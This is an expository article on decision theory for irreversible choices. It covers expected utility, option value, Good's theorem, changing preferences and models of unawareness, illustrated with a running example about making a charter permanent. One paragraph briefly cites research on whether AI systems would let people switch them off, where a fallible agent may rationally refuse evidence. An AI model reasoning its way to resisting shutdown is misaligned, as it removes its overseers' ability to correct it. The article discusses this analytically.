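# Irreversible decisions under unawareness, imprecise credences and changing preferences

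## What makes an irreversible decision a catastrophic mistake?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and values. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person, though writers also apply the theory to firms, governments and, more recently, advanced AI systems. In the standard theory, the agent should take the option with the highest expected utility, i.e. the average of how good its possible outcomes would be, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is. The theory assumes that the agent has thought of every option and relevant possibility, assigns each possibility an exact probability, and will keep wanting the same things. Real agents fall short on all these counts. For most choices this does little harm, because the agent can notice a mistake and change course, but it matters far more when the agent cannot reverse the decision.

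### The charter example

Suppose a powerful agent has drafted a charter, a set of basic rules for a society. Its possible acts are to make the charter permanent (Fix), to leave things as they are (Leave), and to wait and learn more before deciding (Wait). An act's outcome is determined by the act together with the state of the world, meaning the facts the agent does not control. Here, the only relevant fact is whether the charter is good or bad. The utility of an outcome is a number for how desirable the agent finds it.

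| | Charter is good (credence 0.8) | Charter is bad (credence 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Fix | 100 | −100 |
| Leave | 0 | 0 |

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. Nobody has a record of how often past permanent charters were good, so the agent's credence of 0.8 is based on its own judgement of its evidence.

Leonard Savage, whose 1954 book is the best-known treatment of choice without ready-made probabilities, defined an act as a function that assigns an outcome to every state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives his formula for the expected utility of an act *f*:

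U(*f*) = Σᵢ u(*f*(sᵢ)) · P(sᵢ)

Here the sᵢ are the states, P(sᵢ) is the agent's credence in each, and u is the utility of the outcome that *f* yields in that state. The sum is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × (−100) = 60 for Fix and 0 for Leave, so Fix has the higher expected utility. The same holds for any credence *p* above one half in the state where Fix yields 100, since the expected utility of Fix is then 200*p* − 100.

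John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who gave expected utility theory its modern form in 1944, measured utilities with lotteries. Suppose a lottery's two prizes are a good permanent charter and a bad one, and an agent is indifferent between the lottery and the present state of affairs when the chance of the good charter is one half. The present then lies midway between the two charters, as in the utilities 100, 0 and −100. If the agent instead required a chance of 0.99, the bad charter would have a utility of −9,900 on the same scale, and Fix would have an expected utility of −1,900. Only the relative distances between utilities are meaningful, because the zero point and the unit are arbitrary.

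Von Neumann and Morgenstern also proved a theorem that has led many theorists to accept the rule. An agent's preferences over lotteries can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if they meet four conditions, all of which critics have disputed. Completeness requires that, of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity requires that if the agent ranks B at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, it also ranks C at least as high as A. Continuity requires that some lottery between the best and worst of three options is exactly as good as the middle one. Independence requires that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not change their ranking.

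Decision theorists use a decision tree to show the order of events, which a table leaves out. The tree has a choice node wherever the agent picks a branch and a chance node wherever the result depends on the state of the world. The Fix branch ends at a chance node. The Wait branch leads to new evidence and then to another choice node, where the agent can still fix the charter or leave things alone.

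### Degrees of irreversibility

In a decision tree, an act is irreversible if no later choice leads back to where the agent stood. Actual decisions are seldom so clear-cut. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) points out that every act is irreversible under a narrow enough description, because time runs one way. A couple who spend July in Greece can never spend that July anywhere else. People usually call an act irreversible when restoring the earlier situation would be impossible or very expensive, and expense is a matter of degree. Foresters can restore a lost forest, at a price. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2018) also allows for losses that people can partly repair, but not enough.

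The charter example can illustrate these degrees. Suppose the agent would soon recognise a bad charter and could then repeal it, restoring the present state of affairs with a loss of *c* units of utility. The bad case now yields −*c*, and Fix has an expected utility of 80 − 0.2*c*. With a loss of 10, Fix is worth 78; with a loss of 50, it is worth 70. If the loss is 100 or more, the agent gains nothing by repealing the charter, and Fix is worth 60, as if repeal were impossible. A charter can therefore be permanent in practice even if a procedure for repealing it exists.

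A loss can be permanent without being serious. Sunstein's example is losing a wisdom tooth, which never grows back but hardly calls for special precautions. He distinguishes two further senses of "irreversible" that people confuse. Economists call an investment irreversible when the investor cannot recover the money, as with advertising, or with office equipment that resells for much less than it cost. The investor also gives up option value, which is the value of keeping the choice open until more is known. Environmental ethicists tend to mean that the thing lost was unique, so nothing of another kind makes up for it, though they need not think it infinitely valuable. This second sense is a problem for the table above, because an agent that thinks of a loss in this way may be unable to say whether −100 is the right number for it.

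Every option in a decision may also carry irreversible losses. Sunstein notes that cutting fossil fuel use requires spending capital that cannot be recovered, and may increase reliance on nuclear power, which has irreversible risks of its own. Similarly, if the agent's power to fix the charter lapses next year, Leave becomes irreversible too.

This last point counts against giving permanent catastrophes absolute priority. That idea is related to the precautionary principle, the view that decision-makers should err on the side of caution even when doing so lowers expected utility. In a proposal described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bartha and DesRoches drop Continuity and rank outcomes lexically, so that no amount of a lesser good outweighs the catastrophe. If Leave were perfectly safe, an agent who gave a bad permanent charter this status would refuse Fix at a credence of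 0.8, and even at 0.999. But Leave is unlikely to be perfectly safe, since somebody else might impose a bad charter later. The agent would then have to choose whichever act had the smaller chance of catastrophe, however tiny the difference and whatever else was at stake. Stefánsson has made the related objection that the lexical theory is hypersensitive to trivial differences when the harm to be avoided comes in degrees, and its defenders have replied. Expected utility theory avoids the problem by letting a catastrophe count for as much as the agent thinks it should, but the agent must then accept some risk of it. Supporters of expected utility theory add that people already take such risks, as when someone accepts a minute chance of death by crossing a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill.

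### Three senses of "catastrophic mistake"

People who call a decision a catastrophic mistake may mean that its outcome was disastrous. For example, the agent made the charter permanent, the charter was bad, and everybody now has to live with an outcome worth −100.

They may instead mean that the agent chose wrongly by its own standards at the time, given its credences, utilities and decision rule. This is an ex ante judgement, made from the agent's standpoint before it knew the relevant facts. A third meaning is that the agent would reject the choice on better reflection, which involves thinking harder about the evidence, about what matters or about how to decide, but not finding out how things went.

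With a credence of 0.8 that the charter is good, Fix is the right choice ex ante, even though the agent gives disaster a one-in-five chance. If the charter proves bad, the agent has been unlucky but has still met its own standards. With a credence of 0.3, Fix has an expected utility of −40, so an agent that fixes the charter anyway, perhaps out of impatience, makes a mistake by its own standards. That mistake still leads to the best outcome in the table if the charter turns out to be good.

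The earlier agent with a credence of 0.8 illustrates the third sense. It assigned a bad charter a utility of −100 by considering how badly people would live under it, but didn't consider that they would have no way out. Suppose it would have assigned −500 if it had. Fix would then have had an expected utility of 80 − 100 = −20, and Leave would have been better. (Any figure below −400 reverses the choice.) The agent correctly maximised expected utility by its own figures, and the charter may even prove good, but Fix was still a choice that it would reject on better reflection.

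Outside observers find it hard to judge a decision without being influenced by its outcome. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five studies in which undergraduates read about other people's medical decisions and monetary gambles, all made under uncertainty, and how they turned out. The students rated the thinking as better, or the decision-maker as more competent, when the outcome was good, even though they understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had. In ordinary life a bad outcome can be evidence that someone overlooked something, but the design of these studies largely ruled out that reason for considering the outcome. Baron and Hershey note that decision analysts treat the difference between a good decision and a good outcome as basic.

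None of the three senses is enough on its own to guide action. An agent cannot choose its outcome, and if it refused any risk of disaster, it could fix the charter only if it were certain that the charter was good. An agent can also satisfy its own standards perfectly when those standards are foolish. The reflective sense corrects for that but is much vaguer. It is unclear how much reflection is needed and which convictions it should start from, and some philosophers think nobody can check objectively that the result is an improvement. Still, irreversibility bears most directly on this sense, because an agent that changes its mind can act on its new view if its choice was reversible, but not if it chose Fix.

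The line between reflection and new information is also blurry. An agent may think of a way the charter could fail without having observed anything new, yet its earlier calculation did not include that possibility.

### Where the standard assumptions fail

Each of the standard assumptions corresponds to a part of Savage's formula. The formula sums over a list of states for each act in a given set, but an agent with unawareness has incomplete lists of states and acts. P assigns each state a single probability, which an agent with imprecise credences doesn't have. A single choice requires only the agent's current utilities, u, but an agent that plans ahead also relies on having the same utilities when it carries out the plan, which it can't count on if its preferences may change.

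The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a mountaineer who is deciding whether to attempt a dangerous summit. She may have weather statistics for the region, but she has to judge how far to trust them and whether they apply to the day in question. Suppose they are old and come from the next valley. She can say that the chance of fair weather is between 0.5 and 0.9, but she has no basis for a more exact figure. Her credence is imprecise, and philosophers usually represent such a credence by a set of probability functions instead of a single one. If some functions in the set favour climbing and others favour staying in camp, she may neither prefer one option nor be indifferent between them, in which case her preferences are incomplete. Preferences can also be incomplete because of values. Someone may know exactly what two policies would do and still be unable to rank two more people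 learning to read against two more people living to sixty.

Now suppose that the mountaineer has excellent statistics but has never heard of avalanches, so her decision table has no column for them. This is unawareness, which differs from thinking an avalanche improbable, and better weather data will not fix it. She can try to allow for dangers she has not thought of only if she suspects that there are some, and even then it is far from obvious how.

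Finally, suppose that she knows the mountain and its dangers well and plans to turn back at two o'clock wherever she is. She also knows that near the top she will want to reach the summit more than she now wants to be safe. If she had pressed on because the sky cleared, only her credences would have changed, but here her preferences change while the odds stay the same.

Large personal choices often raise this last difficulty. An Oxford University Press blog article (2021) introduces the work of L. A. Paul, who calls them transformative choices. Her main example is whether to become a parent. She argues that, given some common assumptions, including parts of standard decision theory, there may be no satisfactory reasons for making such a choice. Edna Ullmann-Margalit, in *Big Decisions* (2017), had compared decision theory to Newtonian physics, which holds for middle-sized objects but fails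 for the very small and the very large. On this analogy, the theory suits only ordinary decisions, and a permanent charter would be well outside its range. That may be too pessimistic, or at least premature. Sets of probability functions are a fairly modest extension of the standard model, and theorists have had ways to represent changes of preference for decades. Unawareness looks harder because it challenges every existing normative theory of choice, not just expected utility theory.

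### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

A decision tree with two choice nodes is enough to define the main policies for an agent that foresees a change in its own preferences. The standard example is Ulysses, whose ship will pass the island of the Sirens. At the first node, he can have the crew tie him to the mast or sail unrestrained. If they tie him up, he gets home with some humiliation (utility 6). If he sails unrestrained, he reaches a second node, where he can continue home with his dignity intact (utility 10) or stay on the island for good (utility 0). These are the utilities he assigns before sailing, but he knows that once he hears the singing he will prefer to stay. This conflict between the plan he prefers now and what he will prefer when the time comes to carry it out is called diachronic inconsistency.

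A naive chooser treats every path through the decision tree as available and starts on the one that now looks best. Naive Ulysses sails unrestrained, expecting a payoff of 10. But he stays at the island, which is worth 0 by his original preferences.

A sophisticated chooser reasons backwards from the end of the decision tree. Ulysses predicts that he will choose to stay when he reaches the second node, so he rules out the path that leads home from there. This leaves him a choice between 6 and 0, and he orders the crew to tie him to the mast.

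A resolute chooser adopts the plan that was best at the outset and keeps to it. Resolute Ulysses would sail unrestrained, hear the Sirens, want to stay, and still continue home, for a payoff of 10. It is unclear whether anyone could do this while hearing the song. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats Ulysses as falling outside the conditions in which resolute and sophisticated choice differ, because his attitudes change. Defenders of resolute choice have mostly had in mind instead agents whose preferences violate Independence.

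It is also somewhat unclear what the second node represents. If Ulysses is really free there and cares about keeping to his plans, the utilities of the outcomes should include that concern, and he may then simply prefer to go home. If he is not free there, the tree should not show a choice at that node. The agent with the charter is in a similar position if it chooses Wait while expecting the intervening years in power to change what it wants from a charter.

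## When is it worth waiting before an irreversible decision?

An agent that waits can choose later with better evidence, but it goes without the benefits of acting while it waits. In the charter example, suppose that Wait reduces utility by 10 units because the society has to manage without a charter for a few years, after which the agent will know for certain whether the charter is good. It will then make a good charter permanent and drop a bad one. The expected utility of Wait is therefore 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 − 10 = 70, which is better than the 60 the agent expects from Fix.

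If there were no loss from delay, waiting would be worth 80, compared with 60 for fixing the charter now, so the information is worth 20. All of this value comes from the one case in five in which the charter is bad, where waiting lets the agent avoid a loss of 100. The agent should wait if delay reduces the payoff by less than 20, and fix the charter at once if it reduces it by more.

This break-even cost depends on how unsure the agent is. If the agent's credence *p* that the charter is good is above one half, the information is worth 100(1 − *p*), because it saves the agent from a bad charter. If *p* is below one half, the agent would otherwise choose Leave, so the information helps only by revealing a good charter and is worth 100*p*. The value peaks at 50, when *p* is one half. If waiting costs 10, it is the best choice for any *p* between 0.1 and 0.9.

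The value of the information also depends on how bad a bad charter would be, but only up to a point. If a bad charter's utility were −400, Fix would be worth 0 and the information 80. If its utility were even lower, an agent that couldn't wait would choose Leave, and the information would still be worth 80. The agent should therefore never give up more than 80 in utility to find out whether the charter is bad, however terrible it imagines a bad charter to be.

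Investigations seldom end in certainty. Suppose that the agent's study will give the right verdict nine times in ten, whichever kind of charter it is. The agent would fix the charter after a favourable verdict and choose Leave after an unfavourable one, which would lower its credence to about 0.31. Before costs, this policy is worth 0.72 × 100 − 0.02 × 100 = 70. The study adds only 10 to what the agent could expect without it, so the agent gains nothing by paying 10 for it. If the study were right only eight times in ten, even an unfavourable verdict would leave the agent's credence at one half, where Leave is no better than Fix. Such a study is worthless because no result would give the agent a reason to change its choice.

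### Good's theorem

The information never had negative value in these cases. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, for any agent that maximises expected utility, choosing after receiving free information is never worse in expectation than choosing now. Frank Ramsey had already reached this result in an unpublished note, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points to another early version in a 1931 article.

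Suppose that the agent will learn exactly one of several possible findings, E₁, E₂ and so on, each of which has some probability. It will then update by conditionalization, meaning that its new credence in any proposition A will be its old credence in A given the finding, P(A and E) / P(E). Let *b* be the best act on present evidence, and let U(*f* | E) be the expected utility of an act *f* after the agent learns E. Then

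U(*b*) = Σ P(E) · U(*b* | E) ≤ Σ P(E) · max U(*f* | E)

where the maximum is over all the available acts. The equality holds because the agent's present credence in each state is the average of the credences it might have after learning, weighted by how likely each finding is. The inequality holds because, after any finding, the best act is at least as good as *b*. The right-hand side is strictly greater if some possible finding would make another act better than *b*. In the charter example *b* is Fix, the left-hand side is 60 and the right-hand side is 80.

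Good's result is about expected value, so an agent may still end up worse off for having done the study, though it couldn't have foreseen that it would. If the study is right nine times in ten, there is still a 2 per cent chance that a mistaken verdict leads the agent to make a bad charter permanent, and an 8 per cent chance that one leads it to give up a good charter.

Good's proof assumes that learning would use no money, time or other resources and would leave the agent's options and utilities unchanged. Years of study may not meet this condition if they would change what the agent wants, and the prospect of such a change may even give the agent a reason to commit early. The proof also assumes that the states are independent of what the agent does. If the agent's enquiries would turn the public against the charter, they could make a good charter bad. Finally, the proof assumes that the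 agent becomes certain of the evidence it learns, although *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989) extends the result to agents that update on uncertain evidence by Richard Jeffrey's rule.

Some decision rules other than expected utility also permit or require an agent to refuse free evidence. Lara Buchak has defended a theory in which agents may give extra weight to the worst cases. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, explains that such an agent may avoid information because it gives special weight to the risk that the evidence will mislead it. The theorem also fails for agents with imprecise credences under the plausible existing decision rules, according to *Can free evidence be bad?*

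The most easily overlooked assumption is that the agent is certain it will conditionalize and then choose the best act. Neth's dissertation, *Non-Ideal Decision Theory* (2023), gives the example of marking a student's paper. Neth prefers not to know the student's name, since he might treat an earlier A as better evidence about the current paper than it is. In the charter example, suppose that waiting is free and the evidence is conclusive, but the agent thinks there is a chance *q* that it will react wrongly, by dropping a good charter or fixing a bad one. Waiting is then worth 80 − 100*q*, which is less than the 60 from fixing the charter now if *q* is above 0.2. With *q* at 0.3, waiting is worth 50, and the agent should fix the charter without looking. But an agent certain to conditionalize could look at evidence that is wrong three times in ten and lose nothing, because it would know to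 fix the charter whatever the evidence showed.

An agent can have this doubt even if it never makes such an error. Neth, writing about whether AI systems would let people switch them off, adds that exact conditionalization is computationally intractable in general and that any physical system can make mistakes in updating. If there is any chance that the agent will fail to conditionalize, there is some possible decision in which it should refuse free evidence. It doesn't follow that refusal is often right. In the charter example, refusal would be right only if the agent expected to react wrongly at least one time in five.

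### Option value

Economists reached a related result while studying the loss of wild land. It is usually credited to two papers, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974). Both papers criticize the practice of replacing each uncertain future benefit with its average and then choosing as if nothing more would be learned. Anthony Fisher later admitted that generations of cost-benefit analysts, including himself, had done this.

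Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the simplest version of the model. A planner can preserve or develop a tract of land in each of two periods, and land developed in the first stays developed in the second. The second-period benefits are uncertain, but the planner will know them before choosing again. Call them B₀ if the land is then preserved and B₁ if it is developed, and write E for an expected value. If the planner preserves the land for now, the second period is worth E[max(B₀, B₁)]. A planner who ignores the prospect of learning would put it at max(E[B₀], E[B₁]). The first figure is never smaller, for the same reason as in Good's proof, and the difference between them is the option value of preserving the land. (Arrow and Fisher called it "quasi-option value", to distinguish it from an older idea connected with risk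 aversion.)

If the planner develops at once, the later information has no use, because there is nothing left to decide. Ignoring it therefore undervalues preservation but leaves the value of development unchanged. Henry, whose example was a ring road that would destroy public forests around Paris, concluded that planners who work with averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are neutral about risk. Taking later information into account shifts the choice towards the more reversible option, which economists call the irreversibility effect. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, tested this in an experiment on portfolio and investment choices and report strong support for Henry's result.

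Option value is easy to confuse with the plain value of information. The difference shows up in the charter example once the cost of waiting is included:

| First step | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Fix now | 60 |
| Wait, learn whether the charter is good, then choose | 70 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then choose | 50 |

The option value is 70 − 50 = 20, which is the value of the information given that the agent has not already fixed the charter. An agent with no prospect of learning would fix the charter now and expect 60, so the prospect of learning improves its position by only 10. If waiting meant a loss of 25, the option value would still be 20, but the prospect of learning would be worth nothing because the agent should fix the charter now anyway. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) shows that option value is distinct from the value of information in the decision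 as a whole, but bounded by it. In this two-period model, the value of information is a lower bound on option value, and a positive option value is not enough to justify waiting.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, who study business investment, use "option value" for the gain from being able to postpone a decision, which here is 70 − 60 = 10. Fisher argues that their measure and the environmental one are formally equivalent, but his derivation seems to hold only where waiting would be better even without learning, and here it would not be. *Quasi-option value*, an OECD chapter on cost-benefit analysis, cites a later proof by Christian Traeger that the two measures are distinct but related.

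Good's theorem also applies to reversible choices, but the case for waiting depends on how hard the choice is to reverse. If the agent could soon recognise a bad charter and repeal it at a loss of *c*, Fix would be worth 80 − 0.2*c*. Waiting at a loss of 10 would then be better only if *c* were more than 50.

A permanent refusal to act also gives up option value. In the OECD chapter's example, preserving a forest for two periods yields total benefits of 320 if the forest proves valuable and 60 if it does not. Preserving it for the first period and then converting it to farmland yields 140. If the forest does not prove valuable, a planner who has promised to preserve it forever gets 60 instead of the 140 available to one who only waited.

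There are few estimates of how much option value matters in practice, and they are mixed. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, in which option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. In a survey of only 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, respondents valued the chance to learn more first at over 75 per cent of what they would pay for the improvement.

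### When better information favours the less reversible act

For all-or-nothing decisions like the charter, the irreversibility effect is simple to prove. *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein 1980) compares two agents with the same present beliefs, one of which will receive better information before its second choice. Better information can't change the expected utility of an irreversible act, but it can raise, and can't lower, the expected utility of waiting. So if the agent expecting worse information should wait, the agent expecting better information should too.

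Many decisions are matters of degree, however. An agent might make only some of a charter's clauses permanent. Let *x* be the quantity the agent chooses in the first period, and let J be the highest expected utility it can then reach, given *x* and its beliefs after learning. Epstein's condition concerns the slope of J, i.e. the rate at which J changes as *x* rises. If this slope is a convex function of the later beliefs, better information never lowers the best *x*. If it is concave, better information never raises the best *x*. If it is neither, the effect can go either way.

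The reason is that better information spreads out the beliefs the agent might end up with. If the slope is convex in those beliefs, this raises its average, so an extra unit of *x* becomes more valuable on average. For example, Epstein considers a planner who can pave farmland for highways but can't turn highways back into farms. Keeping an extra hectare of farmland adds value later only if the planner turns out to want it, since otherwise the planner can pave it then. This makes the slope convex, so a planner who expects better information paves less today.

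His savings example gives a different result. A person divides her wealth among three periods of consumption. Before deciding how much to invest in the second period, she receives information about the uncertain return. Better information doesn't always make her save more at the start, even though she can't undo consumption. The effect depends on her relative risk aversion, a measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value to her as she consumes more. If it is below 1, better information makes her save more. If it is above 1, she saves less, and at exactly 1 she saves the same amount.

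Suppose that she has 100, her first-period savings earn no interest, she doesn't discount the future, and her second-period investment is equally likely to quadruple or to shrink to a quarter. With a risk aversion of one half, she initially saves about 71.9 if she will learn nothing in time and 73.8 if she will learn the return exactly. With a risk aversion of 2, the figures are 71.1 and 70.3. Better information gives her a reason to save more, so that she can use what she learns. It also improves her prospects for any given amount of savings, so she can afford to consume more now. The second effect is stronger when her risk aversion is above 1.

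Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) found a similar condition for cutting consumption of a substance that may prove toxic. The prospect of scientific progress justifies earlier prevention only if the decision-maker's prudence (roughly, the strength of their motive to save against uncertainty) is more than twice their absolute risk aversion. If relative risk aversion is constant, as in Epstein's example, it must again be below 1.

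The importance of these exceptions is disputed. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, point out that Epstein's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the effect may hold even where the condition fails. They also argue that the true exceptions are rather special and probably unimportant in practice. Under the more direct test in *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the effect holds if information becomes more valuable as the agent's flexibility increases. That paper also confirms that the effect fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods, as in Epstein's example when risk aversion is high. For an agent deciding how much of a charter to entrench, the prospect of learning is usually, but not always, a reason to entrench less.

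### When delay is irreversible

Advice to "keep options open" is harder to follow when waiting also closes options. Suppose there is a chance λ that the agent will lose the power to fix the charter while it studies the question, in which case things stay as they are. Waiting is then worth 80(1 − λ) − 10, which falls to 60 at λ = 0.125, so a one-in-eight chance of missing the opportunity is enough to cancel the advantage of waiting.

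A rival who acts first may do more damage than a lapsed opportunity would. If the rival would impose a permanent charter worth −100, and the agent could prevent this by fixing its own charter first, the agent should stop waiting when the chance that the rival will act first exceeds about 5.6 per cent. If the rival's charter would be worth 50, the threshold rises to one in three. The agent therefore needs to know how bad the rival's charter would be, as well as how likely the rival is to act. It should also consider the effect of its own haste, because two agents who each fear that the other will move first may both rush, even though both would prefer that neither did.

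Harm can also accumulate during the delay. The OECD chapter discusses the argument that governments should postpone action on climate change until the science improves, so that they avoid spending money they can't recover. If warming is real, though, it continues while they wait, and some of it is irreversible. Acting and waiting then both have option value, and it is unclear without figures which has more.

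The same problem arises if the agent doesn't know how long its study will take. Suppose each year without a charter reduces the value of waiting by 10, and each year of study has a one-in-three chance of settling the question. The agent can expect to wait three years, which reduces the value of waiting by 30, to 50, so Fix is better. If the chance is one in two, the expected reduction is 20 and the two options are equal. If nothing can resolve the agent's ignorance, the agent gains nothing by waiting.

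Hanemann (1985) observes in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time whether or not the planner developed the land. Sometimes, though, it arrives only if somebody acts. In *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, Charlier studies the case in which an irreversible commitment is the only way to learn, using the release of genetically modified organisms as an example, and shows that the irreversibility effect can then disappear. If the agent could discover the charter's faults only by making it permanent, waiting would be worth 60 − 10 = 50. A temporary charter would let the agent learn without an irreversible commitment, if people behaved under it as they would under a permanent one and the agent could really end it.

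All these calculations require the agent to list in advance what it might learn. Waiting also gives it time to notice possibilities missing from that list, such as an unforeseen way for the charter to fail. We can't use Good's proof to value this benefit, because an agent that hasn't conceived of a possibility has no prior credence in it to update.

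## How should beliefs change when a new possibility comes to mind?

Suppose the agent with the charter has considered two possibilities, that people will do well living under the rules as written and that they will do badly. The agent then realizes that later officials might keep the charter's wording but reinterpret it to suit themselves. It had no earlier credence in this possibility, so it needs a rule other than conditionalization to revise its beliefs.

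### Unawareness and zero probability

An agent that has never thought of reinterpretation has no opinion about whether it will happen, whereas an agent that gives it a credence of 0 is certain that officials will keep to the original meaning and would bet heavily on this.

Schipper (2011), in *Preference-Based Unawareness*, expresses this difference in terms of choices. An event is null for an agent if the agent's preferences never depend on what an act yields in that event. If the agent considers an event impossible, the event is null but its negation is not, whereas if the agent is unaware of the event, both are null. For example, if someone buying a firm has missed a liability in the fine print, her choice doesn't depend on what she would owe if the liability fell due or on what she would keep if it didn't. This is hard to test directly because, as Piermont (2021) points out in *Unforeseen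 Evidence*, describing a bet to someone may change what they are aware of.

Theorists have several ways to handle evidence that an agent had thought impossible, such as giving the agent a backup probability function for when the main one fails. These methods don't apply when a new possibility comes to mind, because the agent had assigned it no probability, not even 0. Replacing the agent's single probability function with a set of them doesn't help either. Svetlova and van Elst (2014), in *Decision-Theoretic Approaches to Non-Knowledge in Economics*, stress that most economic work using such sets still assumes a complete list of states.

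### Why one list of states is not enough

Economists usually model knowledge with a list of states and, for each state, the set of states the agent would then consider possible. An event is a set of states, and the agent knows an event if it holds in every state the agent considers possible. In the most common version, an agent that doesn't know something always knows that it doesn't know it. This is wrong when the agent is unaware of a possibility. For example, it may never occur to a man having a house built that city regulations could forbid his driveway. If they do, he doesn't know about the problem, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know.

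Some economists therefore dropped this condition and hoped that the looser models would represent unawareness. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, proved that they can't, given three conditions:

- *Plausibility*: if the agent is unaware of an event, it doesn't know the event, and it doesn't know that it doesn't know it.
- *KU introspection*: the agent never knows that it is unaware of a particular event. (It may still know that it is unaware of something or other.)
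- *AU introspection*: if the agent is unaware of an event, it is also unaware of being unaware of it.

The standard models also assume *necessitation*, meaning that the agent always knows any event that holds in every state. Suppose the agent is unaware of some event E. By AU introspection, it is also unaware that it is unaware of E. By plausibility, it then doesn't know that it doesn't know that it is unaware of E. But by KU introspection, "the agent doesn't know that it is unaware of E" holds in every state, so by necessitation the agent does know this. This is a contradiction, so the agent can't be unaware of anything.

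Dekel and his co-authors illustrate the problem with a story about Sherlock Holmes. The dog would have barked at a human intruder, and the cat would have howled at a canine one. Holmes hears neither and infers that nobody came. Watson also hears neither but draws no conclusion, so he still considers it possible that a man came, that a dog came, or that nobody did. He doesn't know that a man broke in. He also doesn't know that he doesn't know this, because he can't rule out the state where a man broke in and he knows it from the barking. Watson therefore seems unaware of the human intruder. But in this model he is unaware of that intruder only in the state where nobody came, so "Watson is unaware of the human intruder" and "nobody came" are the same event. Since he is aware of the possibility that nobody came, the model also makes him aware of his own unawareness.

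Weakening necessitation does not help much. If we assume instead that an agent that knows an event also knows whatever the event implies, then an agent that is unaware of even one event knows nothing. If we assume only that an agent that is aware of an event knows trivial truths about it, such as "if it rains, it rains", then an agent that is unaware of even one event is unaware of everything and knows nothing. This is because all trivial truths hold in every state, so in the model a trivial truth about rain is the same event as one about avalanches.

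Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to combining two assumptions. The first is that every proposition is either true or false in every state. The second is that if two propositions are true in the same states, an agent who knows one knows the other. They suggest giving up the first, because the states in a standard model have to serve as both the modeller's and the agent's descriptions of the world, and an unaware agent's descriptions should be incomplete.

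*Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) argues that the theorem doesn't show that standard models have failed. It distinguishes three notions of awareness and concedes that standard models may be inadequate for one of them, but finds no reason to think they are inadequate for the other two. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, argues that unawareness itself violates necessitation, so necessitation can't be used to refute the standard model. Dropping necessitation would not be enough, given the results from the weaker conditions, and Rathke proposes a revised version meant to leave room for unawareness.

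### Several lists of different richness

The more common response has been to use several lists of states. *Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) gives an example in which the owner of a firm is negotiating with a buyer. The firm is now worth 100. An innovation would raise its value by 10, and a lawsuit would lower it by 10. The owner has thought only of the lawsuit, and the buyer only of the innovation.

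The richest list has four states, one for each combination of whether there is an innovation and whether there is a lawsuit. The buyer's list has two states, "innovation" and "no innovation", and the owner's has "lawsuit" and "no lawsuit". A fourth list has a single state that includes neither issue. A map called a projection takes each state on a richer list to a state on a poorer one by removing the details that the poorer list leaves out. For example, "innovation and lawsuit" becomes "innovation" on the buyer's list. Whatever the true state is, the buyer considers possible only states from her own list, and in those states "there will be a lawsuit" is neither true nor false.

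This blocks the impossibility proof. "The buyer doesn't know that she is unaware of the lawsuit" is true in every state where anyone could express it, but expressing it requires vocabulary she lacks. She can therefore fail to know it and still know every trivial truth about the things she is aware of. Heifetz and colleagues show that their model satisfies all three conditions of the impossibility theorem.

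In the example, the buyer offers 100. She expects the firm to be worth 100 or 110, and the owner expects 90 or 100, so both are eager to trade. Each finds the other's willingness reasonable, because each supposes the other values the firm at 100. Standard models rule out such a trade between rational people who are never certain of anything false, since each would take the other's eagerness as a reason not to trade.

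### Splitting a possibility and adding one

These models describe what an agent can think of at a given moment. When the agent thinks of a new possibility, how its credences should change depends partly on how that possibility relates to the old ones.

Sometimes the agent splits a possibility it already had. For example, it may realise that bad rules could do harm either by keeping people poor (utility −100) or by letting a majority persecute a minority (utility −500). Both belong to the old state in which the rules are bad, so it seems natural to keep the total credence in that state at 0.2. Splitting can still change the decision. If *s* is the share of the 0.2 that goes to persecution, the expected utility of Fix is 60 − 80*s*, and Leave is better when *s* is above three quarters.

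At other times the agent adds a possibility outside everything it had considered. The agent had assumed that people would live under the rules as written, so reinterpretation of the rules belongs to neither of its old states. To give reinterpretation any credence, the agent must lower its credence in at least one of those states.

### Reverse Bayesianism

Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for both cases in 2013, and derived it from conditions on an agent's preferences. They call it reverse Bayesianism. For any events E and F that the agent had already conceived of,

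P₁(E) / P₁(F) = P₀(E) / P₀(F)

where P₀ is the agent's credence before the discovery and P₁ its credence afterwards. When the agent only splits an old possibility, F can be the event that includes every state, which has a probability of 1 both before and after. All the old credences then stay exactly as they were. When the agent adds a possibility, its old credences shrink in proportion to make room.

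The rule rests on the idea that noticing a third possibility gives the agent no reason to favour either of the first two more than before. It is called "reverse" because it undoes conditionalization. If the agent later ruled out the new possibility and conditionalized, it would return to its original credences.

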